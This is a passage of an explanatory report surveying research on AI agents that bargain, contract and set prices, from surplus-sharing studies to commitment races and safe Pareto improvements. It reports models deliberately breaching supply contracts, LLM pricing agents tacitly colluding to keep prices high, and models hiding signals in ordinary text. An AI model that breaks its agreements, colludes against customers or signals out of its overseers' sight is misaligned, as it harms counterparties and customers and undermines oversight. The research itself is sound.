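Bergemann and colleagues found large differences in how much of the surplus each model got when it reached a deal.

| Model | Provider | Share as buyer | Share as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | 47% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 45% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 35% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 34% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 24% | 58% |

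Sellers generally did better, probably because they posted the first price. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs. o3 then conceded quickly enough to close the deal. It had the highest deal rate in both roles, so its high opening price didn't lose it deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share of the surplus and the fewest deals.

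Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how a stronger model affects trades of real possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then traded for a week without human approval. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The researchers also ran three parallel markets. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of having Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the strongest.

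People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals each than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and for $65 when Opus did.

Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a study of simulated consumer sales in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have in an even match, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. The two percentages have different bases, so they don't show that sellers have more to lose. If the shelves sell for 88, a 2% increase costs the retailer 1.76, or 15% of its gain of 12, while a 14% loss of profit costs the maker 1.12 of its gain of 8.

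### Habits that capability doesn't explain

Liang and Xu also found that when both models come from the same provider, the stronger one gets more. GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus when it bought from the stronger GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. Across providers, however, they conclude that a model's provider predicts who gets the larger share better than its capability does.

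When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu then matched the three providers' flagship models against each other. The table shows the buyer's share in both sets of results.

| Seller's model | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
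| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was the best buyer against every seller and the softest seller against every buyer. Capability alone can't explain this pattern, because a generally weak model would do badly in both roles. Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest buyer in matches between providers, with an average share of 67%. But that average is raised by deals with Qwen3-Max as the seller, which Qwen3-Max's own average leaves out because it had that seller only in matches with itself. A company choosing among these three models would do best to buy with Qwen3-Max and sell with GPT-5.2.

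Bergemann and colleagues' results fit less well with the idea that the provider matters most. Google's two models were 21 percentage points apart as buyers, and OpenAI's two were 19 points apart as sellers. Bergemann and colleagues' tournament included models of very different strength, while Liang and Xu compared providers using only their flagship models, so capability could affect the tournament results more. Bergemann and colleagues also put expert bargaining advice in every prompt, which may have overridden some of the models' habits.

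The evidence supports testing the particular model in the particular role. A provider's name is a rough guide to how its models were trained, and training can change how a model bargains a lot. When Bergemann and colleagues trained small Qwen models to imitate another model's negotiations, their share of the surplus roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by reinforcement learning raised the deal rate again but reversed some of the gain in surplus share.

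### What instructions can change

Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was. Buyers with a patience of 0.9 got 71% of the surplus when bargaining with sellers with a patience of 0.4. When these values were reversed, buyers got 40%. The benchmark predicts 91% and 13%, so the agents shifted the split in the predicted direction but kept it closer to even. Which side proposed first had little effect on the split.

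They report that patience accounts for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that four factors explain. Together, those factors explain only 15% of all the variation, and they don't include the model's provider. Based on the raw differences, the choice of model appears to matter about as much as patience. Swapping the two sides' patience moved the buyer's share by 31 points when models faced copies of themselves. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Max as the seller moved it by 25 to 32 points, depending on the buyer.

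A firm can prompt its agent to act as if the firm were more or less patient than it really is, which is a form of strategic delegation. Rubinstein's formula suggests that the firm should always claim to be very patient. For sellers with a true patience of 0.7, claiming 0.9 gave the best average result with seven of the nine models. But buyers with a true patience of 0.9 earned more with five of the nine models when the prompt understated their patience. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so the gains may shrink in a new test. The counterpart also knew the stated number and accepted it as true, while a real supplier would have little reason to believe it.

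Instructions about bargaining style are less clearly useful. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether it sold an item or on the price it paid. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference. The higher asking prices may themselves have raised the sale prices, although people with better things to sell also tend to ask for more. The results of Project Swap, which Anthropic ran later, were consistent with this.

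Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) give more weight to prompts in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. They ran a competition in which people from more than 40 countries repeatedly refined prompts for negotiating agents, and the paper's final version covers more than 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, warmer agents tended to get better results, and aggressive agents ended in impasse more often. Many contestants had expected a ruthless agent to win. Since contestants competed on prompts, the competition can show that prompts matter but not whether they matter more than the model. The contestants also put far more work into their prompts than Anthropic's employees did, whose interviews lasted less than ten minutes.

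Warmth helped in this competition, which is compatible with o3 doing so well with extreme opening prices, because warmth is about wording. An agent can politely ask for three times its limit and then come down. Liang and Xu's results also suggest that outcomes depend mostly on the offers themselves. When they removed the text messages and let agents exchange only offers, the agreement rate fell slightly, to 96.4%, and the differences between providers remained.

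How hard an agent should push depends on how much it would lose if its offer were rejected. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with language models and purpose-built statistical agents in trading games with several players. The statistical agents earned the most. They made aggressive proposals, which other players often rejected. A rejection probably does little harm when an agent can try other players, but a buyer that depends on one supplier has more to lose.

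### Losing without noticing

People in Project Deal mostly failed to notice that a weaker agent had cost them money. On a fairness scale where 4 was balanced, they rated deals an average of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, that split could easily be chance.

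A company has professional buyers and better records than someone selling a bike, but it could also fail to notice that its agent got a worse deal than it could have. If a supplier will accept no less than 80 and its agent settles at 83, the supplier sees a profitable sale. It can't tell from the contract that the retailer would have paid 100, or that a different model would have got 90. Anthropic could measure the difference only because it ran the same market several times with different models.

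Companies could do something similar by replaying past negotiations in simulation. Liang and Xu recommend testing the specific pair of models before delegating, because results from a model bargaining with itself don't carry over to other opponents. A large retailer can afford such tests and can switch models when one does badly. A small supplier may have only the agent that came with its sales software, and may not know which model the retailer uses. If so, negotiating by agent would add to the advantage the retailer already has from its size. None of these experiments tested this directly, since they either gave weaker agents to people at random or compared models that weren't representing firms.

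### Terms other than price

The shelving deal can also include payment on delivery, which costs the retailer 2 and is worth 5 to the maker. The retailer's agent should offer it in return for something else, such as a price cut of 3. That trade leaves the retailer better off by 1 and the maker by 2.

Current agents often fail to make this kind of trade, even when they know what the other side wants. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents information about their counterpart's preferences in negotiations over several terms. The agents described those preferences accurately in their reasoning from early on, but did not reliably get better deals. They tended to give the other side what it valued without asking for what they valued themselves.

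The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, more than on what each term was worth to the parties. Cosentino and colleagues then required agents to state what they wanted in return before each concession. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. A company that reads its agent's transcripts could therefore think the deal is better than it is.

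Liang and Xu's agents also lost more through poor terms than through failed talks. Poor terms in otherwise profitable contracts caused 63% of the shortfall from the maximum surplus, failed deals caused 24%, and loss-making contracts caused 12%. The strongest models came within about 1% of the maximum, but their contracts had only two terms, and the prompts gave them the formula for profit.

People also miss possible gains in negotiations like these, so it is fair to compare agents with people as well as with a perfect deal. *PieArena* (2026) compared language models with students at an elite business school, using 167 human negotiation sessions and more than 25,000 by agents, and found that the leading models performed at MBA level. That is a high standard for the small contracts that companies now automate, which often wouldn't be negotiated otherwise.

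### From experiments to supply contracts

Most of the evidence that stronger agents get better prices comes from consumer goods. Project Deal used employees' belongings, Bergemann and colleagues used online listings, and the Stanford study used retail products such as iPhones. Stanford HAI warns that suppliers to Fortune 500 companies could lose millions, but the study did not test supplier negotiations. Liang and Xu come closest to a supply contract, with a stylized game that has one product, known production costs and a single meeting.

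It also has no other customers or suppliers. If another customer offers the maker 92, the maker can refuse anything less from the retailer, however skilled the retailer's agent is. This competition could shrink a stronger agent's advantage, provided that the rival firms' agents don't fix prices.

An agent still has to find the best alternative. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a seller negotiated privately with several buyers but had too few messages to finish every conversation. General-purpose models tended to focus on the highest early bid and neglect buyers who might have paid more. A model trained on the profit from its deals learned to probe more buyers and earned substantially more than leading general-purpose models. A company with many possible suppliers might therefore gain more from an agent that searches well among them than from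 one that bargains hardest with a single supplier.

Deployed systems also have controls that Liang and Xu deliberately left out, such as cost databases, approval rules and human sign-off. A simple program that calculates the profit before signing could have stopped the loss-making contracts, and they consider such a check essential for weaker models. But it would approve any price that leaves both firms with a profit, whether 81 or 99.

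## What makes an agreement between agents hold

Suppose the retailer and the shelving maker have agreed on $88,000, with half due after delivery. The maker can still cheat by using thinner steel to save money, and the retailer can cheat by inventing a complaint to keep the second payment. Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side chooses to cooperate (here, keep the agreement) or defect (break it) without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the retailer's payoff first and the maker's second.

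| | Maker cooperates | Maker defects |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Retailer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the maker cooperates, the retailer gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the maker defects, the retailer gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The retailer does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for the maker, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

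Now suppose someone fines each side 3 for defecting. Defecting then yields 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, while cooperating still yields 3 and 0. Cooperation is the best choice whatever the other side does, and if both sides see this, neither pays the fine. Any fine above 2 would work if defectors were always caught. A fine of 3 works only if the chance of getting caught is above two-thirds, because at two-thirds, defecting against a cooperator yields an average of 5 − 3 × 2/3 = 3, the same as cooperating.

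Companies can often rely on a court to enforce an agreement, and governments usually can't. Both can also use other mechanisms, several of which are compared in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Six language-model agents were told to maximize their own points and played four games of this general type against each other, making more than 50,000 decisions. In the table below, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users keep switching to the models that earn more.

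| Device | Average score | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, who see the agent's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| New partners, who also see its past partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| A mediator that decides for both | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A contract with payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a device such as repetition, a mediator or contracts, all the newer models defected almost every time, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. Competition between models slightly reduced cooperation in that case, but greatly increased it when one of those three devices was available. This is encouraging, although the simulation only changed how common each of the six agents was and did not include new models trained to exploit the devices.

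Tewolde and colleagues also prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every device in the table, though everyone defecting remains one as well. For reputation, they prove the strongest version of this result only when past partners' records are visible. The differences in score therefore reflect how well the models used each device, at least as the researchers built it.

### Messages that bind nobody

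The simplest way to support an agreement is to promise to keep it. Economists call messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs "cheap talk", and in a single prisoner's dilemma it shouldn't help. An agent that has promised to cooperate still earns more by defecting, and a counterpart that understands this will ignore the promise. Cheap talk is more useful when interests coincide, for example when two firms only need to clarify what a delivery date means.

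Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested four small models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. They ran 19,200 pairings of ten rounds each. In half of the pairings, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every round. Agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Messages also raised the share of cooperative moves by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game.

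The average combines very different results from the four models. Without messages, two of them switched moves more than 90% of the time, mostly by alternating mechanically, and most of the overall effect comes from ending that habit. The models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a company would probably use a much larger one for an important contract. Lorè and colleagues measured how steady the agents' behavior was, not whether they kept their word, so an agent that defects in every round counts as perfectly steady.

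### Repeated dealings and reputation

A promise is more reliable between firms that expect to trade again. Suppose each round has a probability d of being followed by another, and each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If both keep cooperating, each gets 3 points per round, for an expected total of 3 / (1 − d). An agent that defects at once gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later one, for an expected total of 5 + d / (1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if d is 1/2 or more. If d is 0.8, the expected total is 15 for cooperating and 9 for defecting.

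Cooperation that relies on repeated dealings unravels if both sides know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Agents also have to recognize each other from one round to the next. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) note in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that AI agents can start up and shut down at will, so they may not have a stable reputation. A company would do better to keep records on the firm behind the agent than on the agent itself.

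A reputation system lets an agent's new partners see how it treated others. Online marketplaces depend on such systems, but reputation was the least effective device in *CoopEval*. The agents even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

Part of the difficulty is that a record needs interpretation. If a firm defected against a known cheat, its record looks like the cheat's unless the reader can also see whom the firm was dealing with. Yet showing agents this extra history lowered the score. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that the extra history may have been clutter, and that the agents had no way to agree on what counts as good conduct. A simple rating might work better than a raw history, but the experiment did not include one.

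### Contracts with payments

Two firms can also agree that whoever defects will pay the other 3. A lone defector then keeps 5 − 3 = 2, and its victim gets 0 + 3 = 3. If both defect, the payments cancel and each gets 1. A firm now gets 3 by cooperating, whatever the other does, and only 2 or 1 by defecting. For a firm that cooperates, this contract is better than a system of fines because the firm is compensated if the other side cheats. The contract takes effect only if both firms accept it. Tewolde and colleagues cite an earlier proof that payment offers don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each side commits to its offer separately.

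Contracts got the highest average score in *CoopEval*, but the gains varied by model. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

The form of a contract matters as well. In the experiment by Wyse and colleagues, two agents cross a small board of red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of its color, and each agent starts with chips of only one color, so it often needs the other's help. An agent can promise to spend a chip on the other's move later and then break the promise. Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Without contracts, agents failed to spend 32% of the chips they had promised on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these agents had run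 out of chips.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another model turned the agreement into structured terms listing who pays for which square, and the game software moved the chips automatically. This raised the agents' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the other model reread the negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move.

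On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the automatic contract and 46% with the ordinary-language one. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, on average slightly too few to finish. But agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed half as many further trades, apparently because they thought the contract already gave them what they needed.

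On boards where only one agent needed help, automatic contracts raised that agent's reward by 68% and did not significantly change the other's, so a powerful buyer might see little reason to sign such a contract. These results come from models playing copies of themselves, usually once per board.

### Contracts that nobody enforces

Software can move chips automatically, but it can't easily check the thickness of steel. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when carrying out the contract is up to them. It tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated supply contracts, mainly for catering.

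The agents first negotiated in free text, and 159 of 162 negotiations ended in agreement. About 15% of the agreements could be expected to leave a party worse off than no deal, mostly in settings where prices, spoilage and delivery losses varied a lot. None of the contracts included a clause on what to do if a delivery fell short, even though such clauses could have helped.

Each model then carried out ready-made contracts over 11 simulated weeks of payments and deliveries, in 4,860 games overall. Against a scripted counterpart that kept to the contract as long as the model did, the models broke it first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The highest rate, 90%, was GPT-5.6 Sol's as a customer. It typically withheld the final payment once all the goods had arrived, an example of the last-round problem. Among suppliers, Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate, 42%. In one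 example, it delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then deliberately stopped.

Breaches were about as frequent when the contract was easy to keep, so difficulty doesn't explain them. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classified 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate. The models were much better at defending themselves. When a counterpart cheated first, they stopped complying in roughly 90% to 100% of games, though Claude Opus 5 was slow to stop as a supplier and lost money as a result.

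The agents had instructions to maximize their own payoff, and the simulation had no court, penalties or repeat business. The breaches therefore resulted partly from those instructions. When Sajja and colleagues told agents not to breach first, or that they would deal with the same party again, the breach rate fell to between 3% and 13%, but the agents also earned less. The principals therefore face a prisoner's dilemma of their own, because each wants the other's agent to be forbidden to cheat but would profit from leaving its own agent free to do so. A deposit or an escrow account for the last payment would protect a supplier without relying on the customer's prompt.

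### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator in this sense is a third party that decides for any side that delegates to it, following a plan both sides can see in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plan can be to cooperate on behalf of both sides if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a side that delegates alone.

If the maker delegates, the retailer gets 3 by delegating too, but acting on its own it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If the maker acts for itself, the retailer gets the same payoff from delegating as from defecting, so it loses nothing by delegating. The mediator only needs to follow the plan, and doesn't need the power to fine anyone or move money between the parties.

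Both sides have to trust whoever runs the mediator, which may be hard if the operator is one side's provider or earns a commission on completed deals. They also have to choose the same mediator. In *CoopEval*, the agents proposed plans and voted on them, which may have contributed to the high score. Some agents could not use even a good plan. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with a mediator. Its reasoning sometimes identified delegating as the best choice, but it then picked an action at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

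Tewolde warns that such devices may also help agents collude. Three rival shelving makers could use a mediator to keep prices high, just as a buyer and a seller could use one to keep a bargain.

### Programs that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) showed how two sides could make an agreement hold without a third party if each submits a computer program that can read the other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, both can submit this program: "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect". Both programs then cooperate, and each side gets 3. If either side submits a different program, the other side's program defects and the side that changed gets at most 1, so neither gains by changing. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. He proved that program equilibria can produce any achievable outcome that gives each side at least as much as it could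 guarantee itself.

Checking for identical code is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs with the same policy would defect against each other if one was written in C++ and the other in Python. The paper describes programs that instead look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, lets both programs find this proof even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The paper extends the result to programs with limited computing power.

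In a simpler approach, each program cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. Two such programs always cooperate. The 5% rule prevents an endless chain in which each simulates the other simulating it. Against such a program, one that always defects gets a payoff of 5 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2, compared with 3 from cooperating. With three or more players, each simulation can start several others, and the number of simulations can grow very quickly, according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024).

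Language models can't easily produce proofs about each other, since their behavior depends on billions of parameters. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead proposes writing each side's policy as ordinary code and having a language model read the other side's code to work out what it does. This doesn't give the guarantee that a proof would, because the model can misread the code, or the code can be written to mislead it.

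A company would also have to reveal how its agent decides, which could include its reservation value. The counterpart would need assurance that the program it read is the one that will run.

Agents might instead cooperate when they know they tend to decide alike. In follow-up experiments that Tewolde describes, language models generally cooperated more when told that their counterpart was similar to them. But they did so about as much when the similarity score was arbitrary as when it came from a meaningful test, so a dishonest party could probably exploit this by claiming to be similar.

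### Commitments as threats

An agent that can make a binding promise can usually also make a binding threat. Suppose two agents are dividing a surplus of 100, and each can irrevocably commit to demanding 70. If only one commits and the other sees it, the second agent does best to accept 30. If both commit, their demands add up to 140 and both get nothing.

Suppose two agents are dividing a surplus of 100, and each must decide whether to commit to demanding 70 without seeing the other's choice. If only one commits, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If neither commits, they get 50 each, and if both commit, the deal fails and they get nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent commits with a probability of 40%, at which point committing (0.6 × 70) and staying flexible (0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50) both give 42 on average. The deal fails 16% of the time, and both agents average less than the 50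 they would get if neither could commit.

Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. They also note that some commitments are credible only if no human can cancel them. This gives a principal a reason to hand more control to its agent, even though a person might be needed to correct a mistaken threat.

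Agents can also race to commit. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences will want to commit as early as possible, because whoever commits first can influence what the other does. They may then commit before they have learned or thought enough, and lock in incompatible demands. This scenario concerns advanced AI, and the evidence for it is so far theoretical.

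Because checking takes time, two agents can lock in incompatible demands before either can verify what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each demand 60% of a resource. Each could have promised to back down if the demands clashed, but an agent known to back down invites higher demands, so both may prefer to commit unconditionally.

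An agent can protect itself from unfair demands by accepting them only some of the time. If it considers 50 a fair share for its counterpart and the counterpart demands 70, it can accept with a probability just under 5/7. The demand is then worth slightly less than 50 to the counterpart on average, so the counterpart gains nothing by making it. This works only if the counterpart knows the policy before committing to a demand. If the two disagree about what is fair, they will still lose some deals.

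Long relationships may also limit the damage. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) models parties who bargain repeatedly, with each agreement becoming the starting point for the next negotiation. Clashing demands destroy that period's surplus. But if the parties are patient and commitments cost little, in some equilibria they make fair demands almost all the time. The model fits a retailer and its regular supplier better than two governments in a once-in-a-generation dispute.

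### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An agent that expects to get 70 because the other side will give in will refuse to split the 100 evenly, since the split would leave it worse off than it expects to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for changes that are Pareto improvements regardless of what the agents would otherwise have done, so the parties need not agree on what the agents would have done or on what would be fair.

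In the paper's main example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a representative. If both send armies to claim it, they go to war and each gets a payoff of −3. If one claims it and the other only defends its existing territory, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both only defend, each gets 1. A country could also stay unarmed, but an armed neighbor could then invade it, so by default both raise armies.

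The countries can jointly instruct their representatives to raise no army and to treat a clash of two unarmed claims as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then act on the same payoffs as before, so they should bargain just as hard and yield just as often. But when both claim the desert, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. If each representative claims the desert with probability 1/4, which is the symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know this probability to see that the change can't hurt them.

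The result relies on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. This can fail if the representatives can make further commitments of their own. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. This is questionable for people and perhaps for language models, which may react to the word "army". Each country also has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because an unarmed country would lose badly to an armed one. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that programs that read each other could do this.

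A related idea is the surrogate goal, an extra goal that a principal gives its agent so that threats target something the principal does not value. For example, a company could train its agent to react to a threat to delete a worthless file exactly as it would to a threat to delete customer records. Either threat would then give an extortionist the same leverage, but the company would lose nothing of value if the file were deleted. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) compares four ways to build this into language models, the most basic of which is simple prompting. Fine-tuning and a three-step procedure around the model worked about equally well. The agent must also ignore the surrogate goal when nobody is making threats, or it will waste effort protecting worthless files.

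### Why parties might refuse

A safety net can encourage recklessness. Suppose the two agents from earlier, which may each demand 70, agree that each will get 30 instead of nothing if their demands clash. If each still commits to its demand 40% of the time, its average rises from 42 to 46.8. But committing is now the better choice, because an agent that commits gets 70 instead of 50 against a flexible agent, and 30 against a committed one, the same as if it had yielded. If both agents respond by always committing, each gets 30, which is less than the 42 it averaged without the safety net.

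An agent should agree only if doing so won't lead its counterpart to demand more. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that keep their original demands and renegotiate only after those demands clash. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the paper identifies conditions under which each side would choose such a program. One is that each agent can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. Another concerns what each agent believes about counterparts that refuse to take part. The Center considers it an open question how far these conditions can be relaxed.

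The parties may also have several safe improvements to choose from and disagree about which to adopt, so they still have to bargain. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) tested several types of safe improvement on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing among them harder, since payments give the players more ways to divide the gain.

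Sauerberg and Oesterheld also propose bringing in an outside investor. Suppose two players each either push or yield. Every outcome is worth 6 in total, except that each loses 9 if both push. The players sell the investor a security that pays 24 if both choose to push. In that case they commit to carry out one of the outcomes worth 6 instead and pay the investor 24, which leaves them with −18 between them, the same total as a clash. They therefore have the same reasons to avoid both pushing, but they keep the sale price whatever happens. If each pushes with probability 1/6, the security is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players must not influence the price by committing to push more often, and the investor must not influence how they play.

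Developers' early decisions could rule out these options. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval. The rule is meant to keep the AI under control, but it could prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in a conflict where no human can be reached. The Center suggests a narrow exception for that case. A developer would have to weigh the benefit of this exception against the risk that an AI uses it to justify other changes to its values.

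## When companies' agents coordinate against customers

Repeated dealings can help a buyer and a seller keep a bargain, but they can also help rival sellers keep prices high. Each seller's agent only has to expect that rivals will respond to a price cut with cuts of their own, so the sellers don't need to make a deal or even exchange a message.

### Why a high price can hold

Suppose two makers sell identical shelving that costs each of them $80,000 a set to make. Customers together buy one set a month and will pay up to $100,000. If the makers compete for each order, the price falls to about $80,000 and neither makes a profit. If both charge $100,000 and each wins half the orders, each earns an average of $10,000 a month.

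A maker that charges slightly less than 100 wins the whole month's business and earns almost 20. Suppose the other maker then competes on price from the next month on, so that both earn nothing. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of 1 earned next month. Keeping the high price is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² + …, which adds up to 10 / (1 − d), while undercutting is worth 20 at most. The high price therefore holds if

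10 / (1 − d) ≥ 20, which means d ≥ 1/2.

With n equal sellers, each earns 20/n a month at the high price, and the condition becomes d ≥ 1 − 1/n. The threshold is 2/3 for three sellers and 4/5 for five, so a high price is harder to keep when there are more sellers. Charging 80 every month is also an equilibrium, whatever d is, so the theory shows that sellers can keep prices high but not that they will.

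The "month" in this calculation stands for the time a rival takes to respond. Suppose there is a 60% chance each month that a new product makes the shelves obsolete. Ignoring interest, d is 0.4 if the makers revise their prices monthly, and the high price collapses. If their agents revise prices daily, d is 0.4^(1/30), or about 0.97, and the high price holds easily.

A seller that doubles its profit of $1,000 a day by undercutting a rival gains $30,000 if the rival takes a month to respond. If the rival's agent responds in ten minutes, the seller gains only about $7, which ten minutes of price war would wipe out.

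An agent has to see a competitor's price cut before it can respond. It can check a public website every few minutes, but a discount in a private supply contract can stay hidden for months. Online retail and fuel are therefore more exposed to coordination than the negotiated contracts that companies such as Walmart have automated.

### Four routes to a high price

Rivals can agree on prices. In the early 2010s, two companies selling posters on Amazon's British site agreed not to undercut each other and used repricing software to carry out the agreement. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined one of them in 2016. People made that agreement, but AI agents that can message each other could make one themselves.

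Agents can also adapt to each other's prices without communicating, as in the shelving example. Economists call this tacit collusion.

A shared vendor can coordinate competing companies even if they have no contact with each other. If rival landlords send their rents and vacancies to one software company and accept the rents it recommends, that company can do much of what a cartel organizer would do. Rivals whose agents run on the same AI model might also make similar pricing decisions, even if the model's provider passes no data between them. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for providers and others whose interests an agent may serve without its user knowing. A pricing vendor whose customers are all sellers has an interest in higher prices.

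Finally, agents could hide messages in ordinary-looking actions. In the early 1990s, the US Justice Department accused major airlines of using ticket dates and footnotes in a shared fare database to propose fare increases to each other. The airlines settled. A language model could in principle hide such signals in ordinary text. Motwani and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that most models had little ability to do it, though GPT-4 was clearly better than earlier models.

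### Software that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) showed that pricing programs can learn to collude tacitly without being instructed to. Two programs repeatedly set prices for similar products using Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices, tracks how profitable each one is, and gradually settles on the best. On average, their profits ended up about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level (what a single owner of both firms would earn). When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several periods.

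The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this. A company would lose a lot of money while its software experimented, and a rival could exploit the software once it was running. Many economists therefore doubted that this kind of collusion would arise in practice.

Language models remove much of the first obstacle because they can set sensible prices from the start. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent had access to both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. The agents couldn't communicate with each other and had no information that their competitor was a computer. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

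The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermines profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The profitability prompt led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The table shows averages Fish and colleagues report for the last 50 periods. The product costs 1 to make.

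| Setting | Price |
|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 |
| GPT-4 with the undercutting prompt | 1.69 |
| The same, but told that earlier profit is better | 1.69 |
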